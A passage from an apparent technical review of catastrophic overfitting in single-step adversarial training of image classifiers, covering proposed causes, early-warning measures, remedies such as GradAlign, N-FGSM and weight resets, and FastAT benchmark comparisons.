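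Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that their collapsed network's accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM perturbation and rose again towards the full length. *SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting. On a network trained at 8/255, accuracy was low for steps of 2/255 and high for steps of 6/255, but the reverse was true for steps against the gradient. Some full-size perturbations even lowered the loss below its value on the clean image.

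To find out whether the distorted boundary causes the collapse, one can check which comes first. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training one epoch before a collapse and evaluated the network at the level of single batches, with 196 batches to an epoch:

| Batches | PGD-10 accuracy | Perturbations along the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Stays high | Long ones do more damage than short ones |
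| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Long and short ones both lose their effect |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Short ones do the most damage |

The model had already lost its robustness before the new decision boundary appeared between the original image and the FGSM image. *SORA* shows one image whose loss surface starts to bend a few batches before the collapse, but the bent region doesn't contain any wrong labels yet. The two observations are consistent if the surface bends first and the mislabelled region forms later.

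Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained against one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves just past it. This training also collapsed, but gradually, between about epochs 36 and 65. The attack became too weak because its perturbations shrank, and no new boundary formed along its direction. Collapse can therefore happen without epsilon overfitting, which is one form the damage takes when the step size is fixed. The fixed step size may still contribute to the collapse under FGSM, since Kim and colleagues and *SORA* both prevented it by varying the perturbation size.

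### Features that the network has to combine

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse deliberately. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own coarse pattern and added it faintly to every image of that class:

new image = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, with every entry equal to +1 or −1, and β is its strength. They then ran FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the unmodified images cause no collapse. The result depended on β:

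- When β was much smaller than ε, the patterns made no difference.
- When β was much larger than ε, the network classified images by their patterns alone and was robust.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

Suppose β is 8 levels and ε is 6. At a pixel where the correct pattern adds 8 and another class's pattern subtracts 8, the attacker can reduce the shift from +8 to +2. That still favours the correct class, so the network could classify images by the patterns alone if the images contained nothing similar. But real images have light and dark areas that partly match the patterns, and these can outweigh the remaining 2 levels. To be robust, the network has to combine the pattern with the original content of the image.

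Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested each network on images with the right patterns, without patterns, and with patterns from the wrong classes to see which information it used. The network trained normally relied on the patterns alone, while the PGD-trained network used both patterns and content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until catastrophic overfitting began around epoch 8. After that, it relied on the patterns, and its accuracy on unmodified images dropped.

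The curvature of the loss followed a similar course, rising steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept growing under FGSM, to about 100 times the PGD level. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more non-linear network. PGD training limits the curvature because the attack recomputes its gradient and finds harmful perturbations that a single step misses when curvature is high. FGSM training has no such limit, and once the curvature is high enough to make the FGSM attack fail, robustness no longer lowers the training loss and the network goes back to the features that are easiest to learn.

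Their control experiment is the strongest evidence for this account. They removed from each image any content that matched the patterns, then added the patterns as before. The patterns were just as easy to learn, but they no longer interacted with the rest of the image. None of the combinations of β and ε then caused a collapse, and the curvature stayed low throughout.

The patterns also caused collapses on other datasets, with a larger network, with a Euclidean budget and when the patterns were random. The evidence is thinner for unmodified images. The curvature on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows the same two-phase rise. Removing fine detail from those images raised robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training achieved on the same images, so fine detail clearly contributes at this budget. At 16/255, however, FGSM training still collapsed without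 the fine detail, so other features must also be able to cause the collapse.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a network during training, so that the network gives a chosen label to any image carrying a certain trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the FGSM perturbation becomes a weak trigger for the correct class. The collapse would then be related to label leaking but more extreme, and the network would process the perturbation and the image's content along separate internal routes.

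In a test of random-start training at 16/255, the network collapsed, with 80.80% clean accuracy, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10. A second network's training objective included a term that rewarded perturbations for differing from the running average for their class. This network did not collapse, and it finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

The experiment supports the idea that a pattern shared by a whole class helps cause the collapse. It is weaker evidence that the collapsed network recognises such a pattern, because the extra term also changes the gradients in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards. They attribute the overlap to the separate route dominating the gradient, but the perturbations would also overlap if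 they had turned into noise.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations looked something like noise after their networks collapsed. The perturbations consisted mostly of fine detail and no longer resembled the added patterns, even though the networks relied on those patterns for classification.

A harmless perturbation should leave accuracy at its clean level, while a trigger for the correct class could raise it. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network was 4 points less accurate on FGSM test images than on clean ones, but *SORA* reports that FGSM accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch results suggest that both can happen because the FGSM direction first loses its effect, and the network only later forms a region around the FGSM images that gives them the correct label.

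### Drifting weights

Pan looked for the cause in the weights. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones, and in Pan's runs this average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights collapsed. With w for the current weights and w̄ for the average, Pan measured the network at points along the straight line between them:

w̄ + s(w − w̄), for s from 0 to 1

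After the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, even though Pan recomputed the attack at each point. Over the same line, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, mostly beyond s = 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss. Each update follows the slope of the loss, so where the loss is flat, updates do little to correct the drift.

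The 7.5% change in loss may be larger than it looks, because Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4. If this spreads 0.4 of the target probability evenly over the ten classes, the lowest possible loss is 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 is then about a sixth of the range between those two values. In the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, so the loss on attacked images must have changed considerably.

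Pan found that under plain FGSM training the weights drift in a consistent direction, rather than purely at random, and their average eventually drifts with them. Resetting the weights to their average therefore could not stop catastrophic overfitting in plain FGSM training, although it did stop it in a more elaborate single-step method.

The weight average may stay robust through the collapse mainly because it lags behind the current weights. In Pan's setting, each new set of weights makes up 0.05% of the average, so the 100 batches of the collapse contribute only about 5%. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it stayed robust until training ended, which a delay alone would not explain.

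### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different stages of one process. The need to combine features makes the network more non-linear, which causes the single-step attack to fail. Training then proceeds as if the images were clean, the weights move away from the robust solution, and the boundary around the FGSM images becomes distorted. The length and direction of the training perturbations affect how much non-linearity it takes for the attack to fail.

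Some of these experiments provide stronger evidence about causes than others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could switch the collapse on by adding patterns and off by removing the interaction, which identifies a cause in the modified datasets. The alignment penalty shows that the collapse requires a loss of linearity, but not what causes that loss. Resetting the weights would undo a collapse whatever had caused it, so a successful reset provides little evidence about the cause.

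Researchers disagree about whether the training loss drives the collapse or merely fails to prevent it. If the weights drift at random, the timing should vary widely between runs, and slower training should mainly delay the collapse. If the masked solution lowers the training loss, the weights should move steadily towards it once it is within reach. Pan found that the weights moved in a consistent direction under plain FGSM training, which supports the view that the loss drives the collapse for that method. For single-step methods with additional penalties, only half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, so chance seems to play a larger part.

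### Early warnings

Gradient alignment falls before the collapse shows up in accuracy, but measuring it requires an extra gradient. *SORA* proposes PertAlign, a measure that needs less computation. It is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the start of the attack step and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes the first gradient to make the attack, and it can get the second during the weight update by continuing the backward pass through one more layer to the pixels.

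PertAlign is related to curvature. Let g be the gradient where the step begins, H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and d the direction of the step. After a small step of size α, the gradient is approximately g + αHd. The part of αHd that is perpendicular to g turns the gradient through an angle θ, and the cosine of a small angle is about 1 − θ²/2, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · (‖perpendicular part of Hd‖ / ‖g‖)²

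In the two-pixel example used for gradient masking, with the loss u + 0.5v − a·uv, FGSM stops finding the worst corner once a exceeds 0.5. PertAlign declines slightly up to that point, from 1 at a = 0 to 0.99 at a = 0.25 and 0.89 at a = 0.5. It then falls steeply, to 0.32 at a = 0.75 and −0.45 at a = 1.

*SORA* reports that in an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3775. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. Other measures, such as the share of attacked images with a lower loss than the clean image, changed later. Fifty batches is short notice, but a program that checks every batch can change the attack in that time.

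Pan got more warning by comparing the direction of the training attack with that of PGD. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Computing it requires running PGD, however. Measurements taken once per epoch were unreliable. Statistical warning signs appeared before only 3 of 11 collapses, and a 15-point gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy also occurred in healthy runs. Curvature also rises early in PGD training, so a rise alone is not a warning.

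These checks miss some failures. At the end of one training run with Pan's more elaborate method, validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2% and the cosine was 0.854, but test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and below 8% under AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had a similar problem when they added patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After the collapse, even PGD failed to find damaging perturbations, but AutoAttack did find them.

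### Slower overfitting, and collapse with more than one step

Models can also lose robustness gradually during adversarial training, whether the attack takes one step or many. In this decline, called robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images falls over many epochs. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed both kinds of loss in their 200-epoch experiments. With stretched random-start perturbations and a step of 0.75ε, robust accuracy fell without a collapse, from a best value of 43.8% to 36.4% at the end, while with plain FGSM it fell from 40.46% to zero.

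The alignment penalty affected the two problems differently. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in up to 200 epochs of FGSM training with the penalty, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

Training with more than one step can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found collapses with two-step PGD and with "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights. Both methods collapsed only at larger budgets than plain FGSM training. The two-step attack used steps of ε/2, so at a budget of 16/255 each step was 8/255, the same size as the single step that makes plain FGSM training collapse. The alignment penalty also prevented the two-step collapse at that budget.

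Qin and colleagues found a large linearisation error after training with one or two steps and a small one with four or more, which leaves three-step training as a borderline case. The threshold depends on the training settings, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget.

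## Can single-step training be made reliable?

Single-step training can be made only partly reliable. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, the best single-step methods come within about half a percentage point of the robust accuracy of multi-step training and take roughly 40% to 55% as long. But some of them still collapse on certain random seeds, on other datasets or at larger budgets, and detecting the collapse requires a multi-step attack.

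### The cost at stake

Wong and colleagues timed both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor. An epoch took 105 seconds with PGD-7 and 25 seconds with a single-step attack, close to the fourfold difference expected from the number of passes.

The saving over a whole training run was smaller, with one step instead of seven cutting the time by a little less than a factor of three. PGD-7 training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes (10 epochs), while single-step training reached the same accuracy in 6.3 minutes (15 epochs). The original program of Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours on the same hardware, so most of the reduction from days to minutes came from a different network, a better learning rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up multi-step training.

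Wong and colleagues also showed that single-step training can produce real robustness. They trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and used an exact solver to prove what share of test images stayed correctly classified under every perturbation of up to 0.1. This proven robust accuracy was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Noise before the step

The oldest remedy is the random start, known as FGSM-RS. For each brightness value, the attacker draws η at random between −ε and ε, then computes

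δ = Clip( η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y)) ), with α = 1.25ε

where Clip cuts every entry back to between −ε and ε.

N-FGSM, which *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced, draws η from a range −k to k that can be wider than the budget, and leaves out the clipping:

δ = η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y))

*Make Some Noise* treats the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the training image like cropping or flipping. The attack starts from the altered image, so its result can lie outside the box around the original.

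N-FGSM's stability can't be explained by shorter perturbations, which is how Andriushchenko and Flammarion explained the benefit of the random start, because N-FGSM makes perturbations longer. With k = 2ε and α = ε, for example, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, the root-mean-square change is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 1.5ε, compared with 0.9ε for FGSM-RS and ε for plain FGSM. N-FGSM may instead be stable because training on such noisy images keeps the loss smoother around the original image.

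### Penalties on non-linearity

Other methods keep the attack simple and add a penalty to the training loss. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, penalises low gradient alignment:

training loss = L(x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y) ) ]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so computing the weight update requires differentiating those gradients again, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

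The right λ also varies with the dataset and perturbation size. For CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they used 2.5 at 8/255.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the straight-line prediction and uses a scaled step size. ELLE, a method from 2024, also encourages local linearity. In a comparison by Pan and Yao, training with ELLE took about half as long as training with GradAlign.

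### Penalties on changes in the output

NuAT penalises changes in the class scores when images are attacked. The scores for a batch of clean images form a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and the scores for the attacked versions form a second matrix. The penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the difference between the two matrices, so it grows as the scores move further apart.

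The penalty has the same weakness as the FGSM loss, because a network can keep either one small by making the attack ineffective. Adversarial logit pairing similarly made some networks look robust when tested with attacks of only a few steps, although they were not.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations computed earlier in training. If a perturbation comes from the same image, each epoch adds one step to the same attack, although the weights change between steps. A perturbation from a different image can also help. Wong and colleagues got 42.37% robust accuracy when they started from the previous batch's perturbation, compared with 0.00% when they started from the clean image.

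Storing the perturbations takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 GB in Pan and Yao's tests, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM-RS.

### Changing the length of the step

*SORA* presents a training method of the same name, which shortens the step when the loss is strongly curved. Let g be the gradient where the step begins, g′ the gradient at the attacked image, and p the signs of g. Along the direction p, the slope of the loss is p·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate and falls over a step of size α, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a step size of

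α / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The method replaces the α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02 (about 5/255) and caps the result at 2ε. It uses a running average of v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradients. At ε = 8/255, the maximum step is about 5/255 when v = 0, about 10/255 when v = 0.5, and 16/255, the cap, when v is above about 0.68. Each brightness value then moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum.

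The step size stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run on CIFAR-10 but changed constantly on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between values lowered it only to 45.35%.

The budget can also vary between images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each batch into four groups by how confident the network was in the correct class, then doubled the training budget for one group at a time. Training collapsed more readily when the doubled budget went to the low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified. With 32 groups, halving the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

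Their method therefore assigns budgets from 4/255 for the least confident images to 12/255 for the most confident. It reached 59.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50, 3.9 points more than the best earlier fast method in their comparison. However, it also softens the training labels, which Ma and colleagues had found can raise accuracy under PGD without making a network more robust.

### Changing the shape of the step

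FGSM moves a value with a tiny gradient entry as far as one with a large entry. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose a step that treats them differently, called l^p-FGSM:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · ( |g_i| / ‖g‖_q )^(q − 1), where ‖g‖_q = (|g_1|^q + … + |g_n|^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is FGSM, and with q = 2 it is a step of Euclidean length ε along the gradient. The number p in the name satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so a large p gives a step close to FGSM's. For the three-value image used to derive FGSM, with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.001) and ε = 0.03, setting q = 1.05 (p = 21) gives a step of about (0.030, −0.028, 0.022), compared with FGSM's (0.03, −0.03, 0.03).

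No fixed p worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed above a p of roughly 16 to 32, and on CIFAR-100 it collapsed from about 16. Lower values were stable but left the network less robust. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, based partly on

participation ratio = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which estimates how many values contribute meaningfully to the gradient. It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and n if all n entries have the same size. When it is low, the method uses a smaller p. Training took only 2% longer than with plain FGSM.

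Part of the benefit probably comes from taking shorter steps. If all entries of g have the same size, every value moves by ε/n^(1/p), which is about 6.2/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with p = 32 and a budget of 8/255.

### The FastAT benchmark

Papers on single-step training often use different networks, schedules and numbers of epochs, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao built the FastAT benchmark in April 2026 to remove these differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, at a budget of 8/255 and without extra data. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet.

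These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, as the mean and standard deviation over the three runs:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
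| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

LIET came within half a point of the best multi-step method and took 37% as long. N-FGSM scored 2.7 points below the multi-step method and took 28% as long. GradAlign took 80% as long as the multi-step method and was barely more robust than N-FGSM.

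Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they surpass only PGD training without weight averaging. The single-step methods all used weight averaging, so PGD training with weight averaging is the fairer comparison, and none of them reached its 50.49%.

Plain FGSM training kept 37.28% robust accuracy in this benchmark, although it fell to 0.00% in the tests by Wong and colleagues. The benchmark averages the weights and saves the best checkpoint from the whole run, which preserves some of the robustness the network had before it collapsed.

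l^p-FGSM later reached 49.62% in the same benchmark. To do so, Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs, although their main argument is that the method needs neither noise nor a penalty.

### The multi-step check behind every result

Pan and Yao held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on these images, so even the single-step methods relied on a ten-step attack to choose the final network. This check takes 10,000 gradients per epoch, about a tenth of the passes that single-step training needs for the other 49,000 images.

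A network can pass this check and still have little robustness. ELLE's three runs varied widely under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the runs were about equal, they scored about 47% and the third scored about 3%. The same calculation gives the third run about 47% under PGD-10, only slightly below the other two, and 37% under PGD-50.

FGSM-RS also varied widely across seeds, as would happen if two runs reached about 46% and one reached about 37%, the level of plain FGSM. For a method like this, the average over seeds is a poor guide to the result of a single run.

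### Resetting the weights

In 2026, Pan proposed a remedy that lets a collapse begin and then undoes it. After each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. It does this at most five times in a run, with at least three epochs between resets.

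The underlying training method combines cross-entropy on clean images with NuAT's penalty and a penalty on the squared difference between the model's scores on clean and attacked images. In four runs on CIFAR-10, it averaged 50.45 ± 0.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as multi-step training with weight averaging. Each run took 1.05 hours, while PGD training took about two hours.

None of the four runs with resets collapsed, but Pan notes that this is still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Only one of those runs triggered any reset, so the main result includes just one case of a reset preventing collapse. Two of the four runs without resets collapsed, to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

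The threshold leaves little room for error. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, and the first bad epoch of a collapse was always at least 9.6 points below it. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

The check also cannot trigger a reset in a run like the one described earlier, which collapsed while its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images stayed high. With plain FGSM training, the resets left accuracy at 38.34%, about the same as in the benchmark, which did not use resets.

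### Larger budgets and longer training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested several methods at larger budgets, using five seeds and an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy without early stopping:

| Training attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
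| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every column, but its single-step training still did worse than PGD-10 training. The gap grew from 2.5 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 as the budget doubled, and it was 10 to 14 points on SVHN. A single step approximates the worst perturbation less well as the budget grows, even on a network that training has kept fairly linear.

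Early stopping was a weaker remedy at 16/255. FGSM-RS reached only 22.24% when training stopped before the collapse.

Longer training gives a collapse more time to happen. In the experiments above, FGSM-RS was stable over 30 epochs at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. It varied by 5.33 points when trained for the benchmark's 100 epochs, though other settings differed too. Mehouachi and Jabari trained l^p-FGSM for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without a collapse, and saw only the gradual decline of ordinary robust overfitting.

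### Harder datasets

The benchmark's results on other datasets changed the ranking. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, including Pan's later method:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's method with weight resets | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% |
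| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% |

NuAT went from being the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 to performing far below N-FGSM. Pan had the same problem when reusing NuAT's penalty. The penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave 11.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Lowering it from 4.0 to 1.25 and strengthening the other penalty raised accuracy to 27.15%.

No run on these two datasets needed a reset in Pan's main results, so the improvement over multi-step training came from the retuned penalties. Pan chose the penalty settings by comparing the AutoAttack accuracy of many candidates, which may have slightly favoured the winning setting. This search also uses some of the computation that single-step training is meant to save.

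*SORA* tested methods without such tuning, using the same published configuration of each earlier method on every dataset. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM's accuracy fell to 1.90% under AutoAttack. AAER, which penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than the clean image's, fell to 1.89%, while SORA kept 35.54%. N-FGSM and AAER did much better on ImageNet-100, at 15.52% and 17.18%, compared with 18.56% for SORA. A search over the earlier methods' settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets such as CIFAR-10.

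Results on full ImageNet also depend on the training set-up. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% with plain FGSM and 0.1% with FGSM-RS. For networks pretrained on clean images, Mehouachi and Jabari list 0.08% with plain FGSM and 16.49% with FGSM-RS. In their own run, which also began with clean pretraining, l^p-FGSM reached 19.79%.

### Adding a second step

Adding a second attack step is often simpler than adding a penalty such as GradAlign. Two-step training needs three passes per weight update instead of two, so it should take about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM training, compared with about three times as long for GradAlign. At 8/255, it also produced more robust models than GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

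The two steps need to be a suitable size. On CIFAR-10, steps of ε/2 from the original image gave 48.43%. From a random point, steps of ε/2 gave 45.06% and steps of ε gave 48.07%.

At 16/255, two-step training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14.00 points, so training collapsed on some seeds but not others. Adding GradAlign stabilised it, but training then requires the extra computation of both the second step and GradAlign.

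At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, two steps of ε/2 are 2/255 each, short enough for the straight-line prediction to be fairly accurate. One step can also work at this budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 30.6% with plain FGSM training, without a collapse, and 30.5% when they added GradAlign. But when a run takes too much compute to repeat, as theirs did, an extra pass per update can be worth adding to reduce the risk of losing the whole run to a collapse.
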